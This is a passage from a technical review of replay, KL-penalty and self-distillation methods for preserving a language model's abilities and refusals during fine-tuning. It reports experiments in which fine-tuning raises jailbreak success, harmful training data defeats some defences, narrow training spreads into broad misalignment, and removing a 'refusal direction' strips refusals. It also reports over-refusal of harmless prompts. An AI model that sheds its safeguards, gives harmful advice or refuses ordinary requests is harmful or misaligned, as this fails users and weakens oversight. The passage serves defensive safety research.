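Matching logits is slightly stricter than matching probabilities, though only the probabilities affect the model's behavior. The logits (2, 0) and (5, 3) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, yet the squared difference between the two pairs of logits is 18. Buzzega and colleagues preferred logits because converting them to probabilities discards some information.

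### When the old and new lessons conflict

Suppose the earlier model refuses a certain kind of request 95% of the time. The new data teaches the model to comply with requests of that kind, and the developer mixes in replay, so that 90% of the examples show compliance and 10% show the earlier model's responses. If nothing in the prompts distinguishes the two sets, refusals make up 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% of what the model sees. For a refusal probability q, the average loss is

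−0.095 ln q − 0.905 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.095. The best-fitting model therefore refuses 9.5% of the time, and an anchor that looked like protection has preserved a tenth of the original refusals. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the general rule: the data alone determines the best fit in supervised fine-tuning, so replay prevents forgetting only by changing the mix of data.

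A KL penalty on the same prompts doesn't escape this. In the old-to-new direction, the best fit is a weighted average of the two lessons:

(new lesson + λ × earlier model) / (1 + λ)

The model again refuses 9.5% of the time with λ = 1/9 and 47.5% of the time with λ = 1. A stronger anchor restores more refusals only by reducing what the model learns from the new training by the same amount.

Suppose the new data consists of cooking questions and the replayed prompts are all dangerous requests. The model can tell the two apart, so it can answer every cooking question and still refuse 95% of the dangerous requests. A smaller share of replay doesn't change this best fit, although the model may approach it more slowly.

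In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus varying numbers of safety examples, then attacked the model with disguised harmful requests. With 250 random safety examples, or 1.2% of the data, the model answered 14.4% of the harmful requests (the attack success rate). So few examples could not have made the model respond safely about 86% of the time if it had been unable to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones.

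The same experiment shows that covering the categories of harm evenly helps. With 150 random safety examples, the attack success rate was 27.4%. With 150 refusals spread evenly over the categories, it was 20.4%. Spreading the examples evenly without restricting them to refusals gave 23.4%, so coverage accounts for about half of the improvement. The advantage shrank to about one percentage point with 500 examples, probably because a large random sample covers most categories anyway. Increasing the number of random examples from 50 to 150 cut the rate from 50.7% to 27.4%.

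Most real prompts partly overlap. A dangerous request and a cooking question look different but pass through the same weights, so training on one can still disturb the model's response to the other. The model also needs enough capacity for both. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on so much text that it had almost no spare capacity, then taught it Spanish with a KL penalty on text the model had generated itself. However they set the penalty, the model could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

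Before adding more replay, a developer should check whether the replayed prompts cover the behavior that matters and whether any new examples contradict the replayed ones. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, a KL penalty on the new factual answers protected general abilities poorly and slightly reduced the number of new facts the model learned. Applying the same penalty to the model's own answers to general instructions avoided both problems.

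### Refusals after training on mathematics

Alssum and colleagues made the most direct comparison of these methods on refusals. To create their earlier model, they trained the seven-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and on 5,000 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. They then fine-tuned it on one of three tasks: solving GSM8K's school mathematics problems, judging whether film reviews were positive, or writing Python code. They averaged the attack success rate over three sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

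To replay logits, they stored the earlier model's logits on a set of refusals from its safety training. The number of refusals was 5% of the number of task examples, or 250 for mathematics. On each new prompt, their version of Learning without Forgetting matches the last hidden state (the internal vector from which a model computes its logits), whereas Li and Hoiem's matches the probabilities.

Plain fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems raised the attack success rate to 66.0%, compared with 0.5% with replayed logits and 2.7% with Learning without Forgetting. Both methods also lowered the share of mathematics test problems the model solved, from 24.8% after plain fine-tuning to 22.0% with replayed logits and 20.4% with Learning without Forgetting. The pattern was similar for code, where plain fine-tuning gave an attack success rate of 46.4%. Plain fine-tuning on film reviews raised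 the rate to only 6.2%.

Alssum and colleagues then replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful requests and harmful answers, as a malicious customer might. The table gives the attack success rate as a percentage.

| Harmful share of the new data | Plain fine-tuning | Replayed logits | Learning without Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 76.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 83.3 | 3.5 | 55.6 |
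| 30% | 84.8 | 4.8 | 59.9 |

Learning without Forgetting's attack success rates with clean data and with 10% harmful data are identical to one decimal place on all three tasks, and so are its task scores on two of them. Separate training runs on different data would rarely agree so closely, so the same results may appear in both comparisons. If so, either its success on clean data or its resistance to 10% harmful data is unsupported. The jump to 55.6% makes its resistance more doubtful.

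The success on clean data is surprising because the anchor acted only on mathematics problems, yet it almost fully preserved refusals. Kaczér and colleagues tried a similar method that matches hidden states at every fifth layer on the new data, and it had almost no effect on emergent misalignment at any strength they tested. The two experiments measure different things and differ in their details, so they don't contradict each other outright, but a developer should test hidden-state matching before relying on it.

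The conflict described above is a likely reason for the failure at 20%. Learning without Forgetting acts on the harmful prompts in the new data, where the earlier model would refuse but the data supplies a harmful answer. Replaying logits also creates a conflict, since the stored refusals respond to the same general kind of request. At 20%, the data contained 1,000 harmful answers and 250 stored refusals. If every example had counted equally, the harmful answers should have outweighed the refusals. But the squared difference covers the whole vocabulary at every token, so the refusals probably had far more weight than their number suggests.

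Alssum and colleagues also tested replayed text using SafeInstr, an existing method that mixes safety examples into the training data. With 10% harmful data, the attack success rate under SafeInstr was 5.8% for mathematics, 6.4% for film reviews and 7.2% for code. With replayed logits, it was 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7%.

After training on mathematics with 10% harmful data, the model with replayed logits refused 14.4% of safe prompts that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning. But 1.3% is a poor benchmark, because a model that answers three quarters of harmful requests will refuse very little. The results don't include the earlier model's refusal rate on safe prompts, so it is unclear whether replaying logits made the model more cautious or preserved caution that was already there.

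This setting also favoured replay because the stored refusals came from the same dataset used to train the earlier model to refuse. Developers who start from somebody else's model seldom have such data.

### The same examples as text and as logits

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, George Ruellan and Diana Benavides-Prado separated the effect of replayed text from that of replayed logits. They used the same 500 examples for both, of which 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless but dangerous-sounding requests with helpful answers. The responses came from a public dataset, not from the models. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in turn, mixing these examples into every stage.

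The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench and refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set of harmless requests. All figures are percentages, averaged over three task orders.

| | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: wrong refusals | Llama: attack success | Llama: wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
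| Replayed text | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Replayed logits | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Replaying logits brought both models back close to their original behavior, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones. Replaying text made Mistral far safer than it had ever been, but also far more likely to refuse ordinary questions. Mistral had learned a new policy from the text, one chosen by the dataset's writers, so only replaying logits kept the models close to their original behavior.

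Llama's results also help to interpret the 14.4% in Alssum and colleagues' experiment. Plain fine-tuning cut Llama's wrong refusals from 72.4% to 11.1%, and the anchor brought them back. If the model trained with the anchor had been compared only with the plainly fine-tuned one, the anchor would have appeared to cause those refusals.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also examined whether the models still refused by the same internal means. They averaged each model's internal activity on harmful prompts, subtracted the average for harmless prompts and called the result the refusal direction. Removing this direction from the model's activity eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama and 71% after training with replayed logits, but only 6% after training with replayed text.

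Llama still refused nearly everything harmful after training with replayed text, so the text must have taught it to refuse through some other mechanism. The attack success rates would not have revealed this, since replayed text gave the lower rate of the two. Mistral showed the same kind of difference, but it was much smaller, and the mechanism that the anchor preserved there had never worked well. A single direction at one layer is also a crude measure of any mechanism. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that matching an earlier model's probabilities can preserve more than its familiar answers.

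### Keeping a narrow bad lesson from spreading

Kaczér and colleagues tested anchors as a defense against emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four sets of bad answers, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful advice on law, medicine and security. They then asked each model general questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

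They also measured how often each model gave bad answers within the domain it had trained on, and they wanted this figure to stay high. This may seem perverse, but it showed whether a method blocks the spread of a lesson or simply blocks learning. They compared several defences:

- A KL penalty on the new data, with λ = 0.1.
- Random general examples, equal to 5% of the new data, with answers from a public instruction dataset.
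- The same number of selected examples from that dataset.
- The same number of random prompts, with responses from the original aligned model.

To select examples, Kaczér and colleagues first trained several misaligned models on other domains. For each general example, they measured how much less predictable the good answer was to those models than to the aligned one. If the average loss per token was 1.0 for the aligned model and 1.5 for the misaligned ones, the example scored about 0.5. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, and training on them made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers removed them.

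The table averages their results for the smaller model over the four domains, as percentages.

| | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Random examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Selected examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |
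| Original model's responses | 2.4 | 12.9 | 37.2 |

All four defences removed most of the misalignment. The KL penalty also kept the answers coherent, but it roughly halved how much the model learned from the new data. Replay did not reduce that learning. Kaczér and colleagues judged that using selected examples was the best defence overall.

In most domains, a stronger penalty reduced misalignment but also reduced how much the model learned from the new training. For legal advice, 18.4% of answers were still misaligned at λ = 0.03, while λ = 0.3 removed nearly all misaligned answers but left the model learning almost nothing from the legal data. Insecure code was an exception, since λ = 0.03 cut misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and the model still learned almost as much of the bad coding as it did without the penalty.

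Replaying the original model's responses deserves more attention than the paper's conclusions give it. Kaczér and colleagues call this on-policy interleaving, although the responses come from the frozen original model and stay the same throughout training. The figures above come from their full set of runs with 5% added data, because their summary for the smaller model appears to list the 20% runs instead.

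At 5% replay, the model's own responses prevented about as much misalignment as the dataset's answers did, and the trained model was more coherent. The difference in coherence grew with more replay. At 50%, Kaczér and colleagues found that an average of 26.4% of answers were incoherent with the dataset's answers and 13.3% with the model's own, while misalignment was about 0.5% with both. Shi and colleagues had a similar result for general abilities, finding that learning another writer's style itself caused some drift.

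Adding the model's own responses appeared to work even better on the larger model. With 50% added data, misalignment fell from 30.3% to 0.5%, incoherent answers almost disappeared, and the model kept over 90% of what the narrow training taught it. Selected examples gave slightly less misalignment, at 0.3%, but 9.0% of answers were incoherent. With only 5% added data, the model's own responses still left 5.1% of answers misaligned, so the larger model needed more replay than the smaller one. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little.

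These results are mixed evidence on whether anchors preserve values. The replayed prompts were ordinary requests that were not matched to the test questions, so their effect extended beyond the answers in the replay data. But the models that passed the general test still gave harmful advice in response to about half of medical questions, which a person with good values would not do. The anchor seems to have confined the harmful behavior to medicine, but the test had only eight questions, each in three formats, so it could have missed harmful behavior on other subjects.

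### Why a KL penalty can block new learning

Kaczér and colleagues built an arithmetic task called OpSwap to test whether an anchor interferes with learning something harmless that contradicts what the model already knows. The easiest level uses ordinary arithmetic. The next level swaps plus and times, so "4 + 2" equals 8. Harder levels change all four operations.

Plain fine-tuning taught the 7-billion-parameter model to solve between 30% and 38% of the problems at the three changed levels. With the KL penalty, it solved 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. At the ordinary level, it solved 48% with the penalty and 37% after plain fine-tuning. Replay didn't interfere with learning at any level.

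This happens because the penalty compares the two models on the OpSwap problems themselves, where the original model is almost certain that 4 + 2 is 6. Learning the correct new answer therefore moves the model away from the original, and the penalty applies to this harmless change of notation just as it would to a harmful change of behaviour. Replayed examples use other prompts, so they leave the model free to learn the new rules.

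It is still unclear why the effect is so strong. Under the weighted-average formula, a penalty with λ = 0.1 should let the model give the new answer a probability of 1/1.1, or 91%. If the penalty runs in the new-to-old direction and the original model gave that answer a one-in-a-million chance, the best fit is about 68%. Several such steps in a row would lower the chance of a fully correct solution, but not to zero. The training code may average the two losses differently, which would make the penalty stronger than its coefficient suggests.

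The penalty did not block every unfamiliar task. Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model got none exactly right. Plain fine-tuning raised the score to 41.6%, and adding the KL penalty raised it to 44.6%. Each answer was a phrase from a passage in the prompt, so the original model may already have given the right words a fairly high probability. If so, it could learn the task without moving far from its original probabilities.

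KL penalties are standard in reinforcement learning and involve the same compromise. A smaller Qwen model solved 66.3% of a sample of school mathematics problems before training and 90.7% after reinforcement learning without a penalty. It solved 87.7% with a KL coefficient of 0.1, 78.3% with 0.3, and 61.3% with 1.0, which was fewer than before training. When Kaczér and colleagues alternated the reinforcement learning with general examples equal to 20% of the data, the model solved 93.7%.

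*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar contrast when the replayed examples were successful solutions that the model had found earlier in the same training. On mathematics, a KL penalty towards the starting model limited the model's gains, and the model still permanently lost more of its abilities than it did with replay. On coding, a stronger penalty preserved the range of problems the starting model could solve but sharply limited new gains. A fixed reference doesn't protect good conduct or skills that the model acquires after the developer saves that reference, and a reference that moves during training has other problems.

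### What remains when the penalty stops

While it is applied, a KL penalty pulls the model back toward its earlier version, but only once the model has begun to drift. At the start of training the two are identical, so the penalty's gradient is zero. The penalty doesn't remove whatever in the new data causes the drift.

Kaczér and colleagues cite *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), in which Soligo, Turner and colleagues also found that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment. But after very little further training without the penalty, the bad behavior spread beyond its original domain, which matters because later training may not include a penalty.

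Soligo and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by arguing that general misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment in one narrow domain. It requires a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. On this account, the penalty keeps a model at a solution that ordinary training would not have reached. Once the penalty is removed, training can move the model towards general misalignment.

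The result is a serious objection to the idea that a KL penalty preserves values, because a model that had kept its disposition should not lose it as soon as training continues without the penalty. It is less clear how far the objection applies to other anchors. Kaczér and colleagues did not test whether the protection from replay lasts any longer, but replay also works by counteracting the new data during training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which constrains a chosen set of the model's internal features instead of its outputs, found that misalignment returned under extended training even with the constraint still in place.

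Some developers weaken the penalty as training proceeds. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a KL penalty that fades over time, and studies how its timing and strength affect the balance between learning a task and suppressing an unwanted trait. Soligo and colleagues' finding suggests that developers can check any such schedule by briefly continuing training on the same data without the penalty, then repeating the tests of conduct. If the model changes quickly, the penalty was holding back a change that training on the data would still produce.

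## Putting new lessons into the model's own words

Replay and KL penalties add something to training to limit the side effects of new data. A developer can instead rewrite the data so that learning it changes the model less. An ordinary training example teaches someone else's style along with its lesson, and learning that style causes some drift. If the model restates the lesson in its own words, training can teach it without changing the model's style.

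Both versions of Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) put new lessons into the model's own words. In the 2024 version, the model rewrites the reference answers before training starts. In the 2026 version, the model writes its own answers throughout training and learns from a copy of itself whose prompt contains a good answer. Neither version adds safety prompts, so any protection of refusals is a by-product of changing the model less.

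### Rewriting the reference answers

For mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues compared the final answer in each rewrite with the one in the reference. They trained on the rewrite if the two matched and kept the reference otherwise, so the training data still had someone else's wording for the problems the model had handled worst.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on seven datasets, including GSM8K, a set of school math problems. To test safety, they gave the model harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, first alone and then with added text meant to defeat refusals (a jailbreak). To test helpfulness, they had GPT-4 compare the model's responses to 805 general instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives the results for GSM8K as percentages.

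| | Original model | Plain fine-tuning | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | 29.4 | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 99.81 | 82.12 | 87.12 |
| Safe responses under jailbreak prompts | 88.85 | 54.81 | 65.58 |
| Wins on general instructions | 66.04 | 23.38 | 66.73 |

Rewriting fully restored helpfulness but recovered only about a third of the safety lost under jailbreak prompts. The two losses may have different causes. GSM8K's solutions are short, so plain fine-tuning probably taught the model to write tersely, which loses comparisons on general instructions. Rewriting removes that cause. But a rewritten solution still does what the user asked, so it still trains the model to comply. This is the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that Qi and colleagues suggested.

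That can't be the whole explanation, because rewriting worked much better on other sets of helpful answers. After training on Alpaca, the share of safe responses to jailbreak prompts was 52.69% with the reference answers and 86.15% with rewritten ones, so rewriting recovered over 90% of the loss. After Dolly, the shares were 26.54% and 72.69%, a recovery of about three quarters. GSM8K had the weakest recovery of the seven datasets. General instruction sets probably include a few doubtful requests, and a chat model that answers these in its own words may decline or add a warning. Such rewrites would act as replayed refusals, which the model has no reason to write for mathematics problems. Counting the refusals among the rewritten answers would test this idea.

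The loss of safety from training on GSM8K also depended on how much of the model Yang and colleagues trained. They used LoRA for most experiments. When they trained all the weights instead, safe responses under jailbreak prompts fell to 37.31%, and rewriting raised them to 63.46%, recovering about half of the loss.

These figures are only a rough measure of safety. Yang and colleagues judged safety by searching the responses for keywords, so a response could pass because it contained a stock refusal phrase. They also used fixed jailbreak strings and left other kinds of attack to later work.

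The link between rewriting and smaller drift is better supported. Yang and colleagues mixed rewritten and original answers in different proportions. As the share of rewritten answers grew, the model's weights moved less, its responses to AdvBench stayed more like the original model's, and its scores improved on benchmarks of mathematics, safety and helpfulness.

### Hard problems and borrowed phrasing

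A model can put an answer into its own words only if it could have reached that answer in roughly the same way. In *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when it could not. They had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite solutions to competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty, then measured how unlikely the same model was to produce those rewrites without the solution in its prompt.

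They measured surprise using perplexity, which for a single token is 1 divided by its probability. Very surprising passages, with a perplexity of 15 or more, made up 11.89% of the text for the easiest problems and 30.52% for the hardest. Training on rewrites of easy problems improved the model, but training on rewrites of the hardest ones lowered its overall accuracy by 7%.

Zhang and colleagues explain that a token may be surprising either because it is part of a reasoning step the model needs to learn or because the model has copied phrasing from the reference solution. In one example, the original model answered incorrectly that a graph had one vertical asymptote. The rewrite reached the right answer, two, by copying whole sentences from the reference solution.

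Zhang and colleagues apply their remedy as the model writes. At each position, the model with the solution in its prompt proposes six tokens, in order of preference. The method takes the first one that the model without the solution gives a probability above 0.2. If none qualifies, it takes the first proposal anyway, to keep steps that are necessary but unfamiliar. On the mathematics benchmark, the trained Llama model reached 41.6% accuracy, which they report as 16% better than the original and 8% better than ordinary rewriting. On a programming benchmark, ordinary rewriting made performance worse.

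The rewriting method therefore protects the model least when the lesson is least familiar, because the model then relies most on text written by someone else. This may partly explain why GSM8K was difficult for Llama-2-7b-chat, which originally solved fewer than a third of its problems.

### A teacher with the answer in its prompt

The 2026 version of SDFT builds on context distillation, which Amanda Askell and colleagues introduced in 2021. In this method, the teacher's prompt contains extra text, such as examples or guidelines for behavior, and the student learns to respond the same way without that text. Developers can use it to teach conduct directly by putting the rules they want into the teacher's prompt. SDFT uses it to teach a new task while changing little else.

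Earlier forms of context distillation usually kept the extra text the same for every prompt and trained the student on responses that the teacher had written. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, changed both. They gave the teacher a demonstration specific to each prompt, and they trained the student on its own responses. Each update has four steps:

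1. The student writes a response to the prompt without seeing the demonstration.
2. The teacher, with the demonstration in its prompt, computes the probability of every possible next token at each point in the student's response.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the student's, between 1% and 5% in the settings they tried.

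For a prompt x, a demonstration c and a response y, the loss is

KL(student‖teacher) = E[ln p(y | x) − ln q(y | x, c)],

where p is the student's probability, q is the teacher's, and E is the average over responses that the student writes. Suppose the student writes a word to which it gave a probability of 0.30. If the teacher gives that word 0.05, it adds ln 6, or about 1.8, to the loss, and training makes the word less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.60, it contributes about −0.7, and training makes it more likely.

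With the sign reversed, the same quantity is a reward that is higher when the student writes text to which the teacher assigns higher probability. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore describe their method as a form of reinforcement learning that needs a demonstration instead of a scoring rule. It relies on the assumption that a model with a demonstration in its prompt behaves roughly like the best model that training could produce without changing the original much.

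They checked this assumption with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task that required choosing the right software tool. The original model succeeded on 42% of examples. The teacher, which was the same model with a demonstration in its prompt, succeeded on all of them. The teacher also stayed closer to what the original model would have written than a model trained on the demonstrations with supervised fine-tuning did. Its divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for the fine-tuned model.

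The table shows accuracy on three new tasks, and the average score on six benchmarks of older abilities. Before training, that average was 65.5.

| | New task: original | New task: plain fine-tuning | New task: SDFT | Old abilities: plain fine-tuning | Old abilities: SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
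| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

The model learned more and forgot far less. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model all three tasks in turn, it also kept the earlier skills, whereas a model trained with plain fine-tuning lost each skill as training on the next task began.

The six benchmarks cover common sense, general knowledge, programming, common misconceptions and following precise instructions. Their average changed little after science training with SDFT, but this hides a drop in the instruction-following score from 74.3 to 66.8, while programming rose from 65.8 to 68.9. Plain fine-tuning cut instruction following much further, to 35.3. None of the six benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

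SDFT took about four times as long as plain fine-tuning because the student has to write responses during training. It did worse than plain fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model, which made poor use of the demonstrations, but SDFT's advantage grew with model size. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it difficult to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. A method that keeps a model close to its own habits will also make those habits harder to change when a developer wants to change them.

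The student can pick up unintended habits from the teacher's prompt. Students sometimes began a response with a phrase such as "Based on the text", although only the teacher's prompt had included a text. The false statement is minor, but it shows that the student learns whatever the extra text causes the teacher to do, including things that make no sense without it. Shenfeld and colleagues mostly solved the problem by leaving the first few tokens of each response out of the loss, which they call a heuristic fix.

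### Why another study found more forgetting

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about a closely related method called SDPO. In SDPO, the teacher's prompt contains a correct solution the model found earlier, instead of an expert's demonstration. Wang and colleagues compared SDPO, which gives feedback on every token (the "denser" of the title), with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that gives each response a single score.

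They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on four tasks in sequence. The table gives its average score on ten benchmarks after each stage.

| Stage | GRPO | SDPO, frozen teacher | SDPO, teacher moving 5% per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.60 | 61.60 | 61.60 |
| After mathematics | 64.47 | 64.26 | 60.64 |
| After science | 66.89 | 66.97 | 55.31 |
| After tool use | 69.12 | 59.00 | 0.05 |
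| After coding | 69.90 | 52.55 | 0.02 |

With a frozen teacher, SDPO matched GRPO for two stages and then fell behind. Its score on the tool-use task dropped from 48.90 before any training to 9.93 at the end. With a moving teacher, the model stopped working and repeated "\boxed", the typesetting command that draws a box around a final answer. The mathematics and science prompts had specified a boxed answer, but the tool-use prompts required a different format.

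Wang and colleagues attribute this collapse to a feedback loop. The student writes the token too often, the teacher moves towards the student and gives the token more probability, and the next update makes the student even more likely to write it. During the collapse, the divergence between student and teacher fell sharply. A developer who monitored only the divergence would have thought that training was going well, but close agreement with a teacher is evidence of stability only if the teacher has not changed.

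Freezing the teacher prevented the collapse but not the forgetting. A frozen teacher with a solution in its prompt provides a fixed target for the new task, but the loss doesn't constrain how the model behaves on other prompts. This makes the teacher different from an anchor, even though its weights never change.

### Further than the new task requires

Wang and colleagues also prove that SDPO's target is generally further from the original model than it needs to be. Suppose training must raise the model's success rate to a certain level. As in Lee and colleagues' argument, the closest model that reaches this level, measured by new-to-old KL divergence, keeps the correct responses in their original proportions to one another, and does the same for the wrong ones. Any other model with that success rate diverges more from the original, and the excess equals its KL divergence from the closest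 model.

Suppose a model gives a correct answer in plain wording 20% of the time, a correct boxed answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. The smallest change that raises its success rate to 90% shifts these to 45%, 45% and 10%, a divergence of 0.55 nats from the original model. A teacher that has just read a boxed solution might instead give 5%, 85% and 10%, a divergence of 0.98 nats. A student that copies this teacher is right just as often, and the extra 0.43 nats come only from learning to prefer boxes.

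The theorem suggests that reinforcement learning moves the model least, self-distillation more and supervised fine-tuning most. Supervised fine-tuning comes last because the theorem also applies to it, and its reference answers are usually further from the model than the teacher's are. The theorem doesn't prove this order, because it doesn't give the size of the excess or guarantee that GRPO finds the smallest change.

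The experiments are largely consistent with this order. Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation with supervised fine-tuning, while the table above compares it with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues compared all three methods on a Qwen3 model without built-in reasoning. The model's average started at 51.61. After three tasks, it was 71.84 with reinforcement learning (GRPO), 11.63 with self-distillation (SDPO) and 0.00 with supervised fine-tuning. Although self-distillation lowered the average sharply, it still caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

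Those scores partly reflect answer formats. The original model scored 14.71% on GPQA, a four-option science test on which guessing would score 25%, so many of its answers probably failed because of their format. GRPO raised the score to 59.91%, and at least some of that gain must have come from learning the expected format.

### What differs between the experiments

The largest flaw in the comparison is the learning rate, which Wang and colleagues set ten times as high for SDPO as for GRPO, following earlier work on SDPO. Each SDPO update also covered four times as many questions. Larger steps move a model further whatever the method, so part of the extra drift may come from step size rather than from feedback on every token. Repeating the experiment with several learning rates for each method, and comparing models with equal gains on the new task, would separate the two effects.

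The learning rate alone is unlikely to explain the collapse. Shenfeld and colleagues tried rates from half to five times the one used for SDPO, with teachers that moved by up to 5% per update, and their model learned three tasks in sequence without breaking down. Two other differences look important:

- Their demonstrations came from outside the model and stayed the same, whereas SDPO took its solutions from the model's own successes. In SDPO with a moving teacher, both the teacher's weights and the text in its prompt could therefore pick up the student's bad habits.
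- They limited responses in these tasks to 2,048 tokens, while Wang and colleagues allowed 14,336. A longer response gives a repeated token many more chances to gain support.

The number of training tasks also affects how the methods compare. The original SDPO paper, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), trained a model on one coding task and found a better balance between learning and forgetting than with GRPO. Wang and colleagues found almost no difference in the overall average after their first task, at least with a frozen teacher, but a gap appeared at the third. Results from a single round of training are therefore a poor guide to how a method will affect a model that its developer keeps updating.

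Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) question the belief that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting in models that handle both images and text. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, they argue that researchers have not tested this belief well enough.

Several experiments support changing the teacher slowly. On mathematics, Wang and colleagues replaced a teacher that moved 5% at every update with one that made an equivalent move every ten updates and stayed frozen in between. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 65.34 to 71.84, and a permanently frozen teacher reached 71.88.

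### Learning new facts

Zhu and colleagues found a different weakness in SDFT. It relies on the student's own attempts, which are not useful to correct when the student has no knowledge of the subject. Their method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation, also gives the teacher the reference answer, but it compares the two models' predictions on that answer, so the student generates no text during training. The loss is the teacher-to-student KL divergence.

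They tested both methods on 400 questions about news more recent than the models' training data. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 1.5% correctly before training, 36.75% after plain fine-tuning, 38% after Gold-Conditioned Distillation and only 10.25% after SDFT. SDFT preserved old abilities best, but the model had learned so few of the new facts that little could have caused forgetting.

This seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, whose model answered 89% of questions about recent natural disasters fully correctly after SDFT, compared with 80% after plain fine-tuning. The teacher's prompt probably explains part of the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues included both the relevant article and the answer, and accuracy fell to 37% when they removed the article. Zhu and colleagues included only the answer. They also used a smaller model and reversed the direction of SDFT's KL divergence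 because of a known issue in the published code.

Gold-Conditioned Distillation prevented little of the forgetting in the news experiment. The Qwen model averaged 64.39 on five older benchmarks before training, 57.44 after plain fine-tuning and 57.90 after Gold-Conditioned Distillation. The difference may be small because both methods removed most of the model's original token preferences. In the tool-use task, where the teacher's prediction of the reference answer's next token was uncertain, the original model gave its five most likely tokens a combined probability of 0.88. Plain fine-tuning cut the probability of those same tokens to 0.05, and Gold-Conditioned Distillation cut it to 0.10.

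Learning new facts can also damage old knowledge directly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other facts it had known beforehand peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

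Kaplan and colleagues propose a remedy they call self-distillation. They save a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, freeze it, and add a KL penalty for drifting from that copy on the new data. This anchors the model, as Li and Hoiem's method did, but doesn't put anything into the model's own words. The loss of old facts shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before.

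In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a KL penalty on new data blocked the learning of changed arithmetic. The difference may arise partly because the earlier model was certain about arithmetic but had no firm answer to questions about unknown facts. The scoring also helps, because the model can be less confident in the new answer than it would be after plain fine-tuning and still give that answer first. In a simplified case with two possible answers, the penalty that Kaplan and colleagues used leaves the new answer with a probability of about 0.63, even if the earlier model gave it almost none.

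They also investigated why the old facts disappeared. They taught the model about invented places in real countries, giving some realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. After 10,000 such facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points with realistic names and 2.1 with codes. With a million facts, the loss reached 39 points with names and at most 4 with codes. New facts therefore interfere mainly with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

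Refusals don't seem to follow this rule in any simple way. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on school mathematics damaged refusals more than training on most other data did, even though school mathematics has little in common with requests for help with a crime. A method that protects factual knowledge may therefore not protect the model's conduct.

### What the studies counted as forgetting

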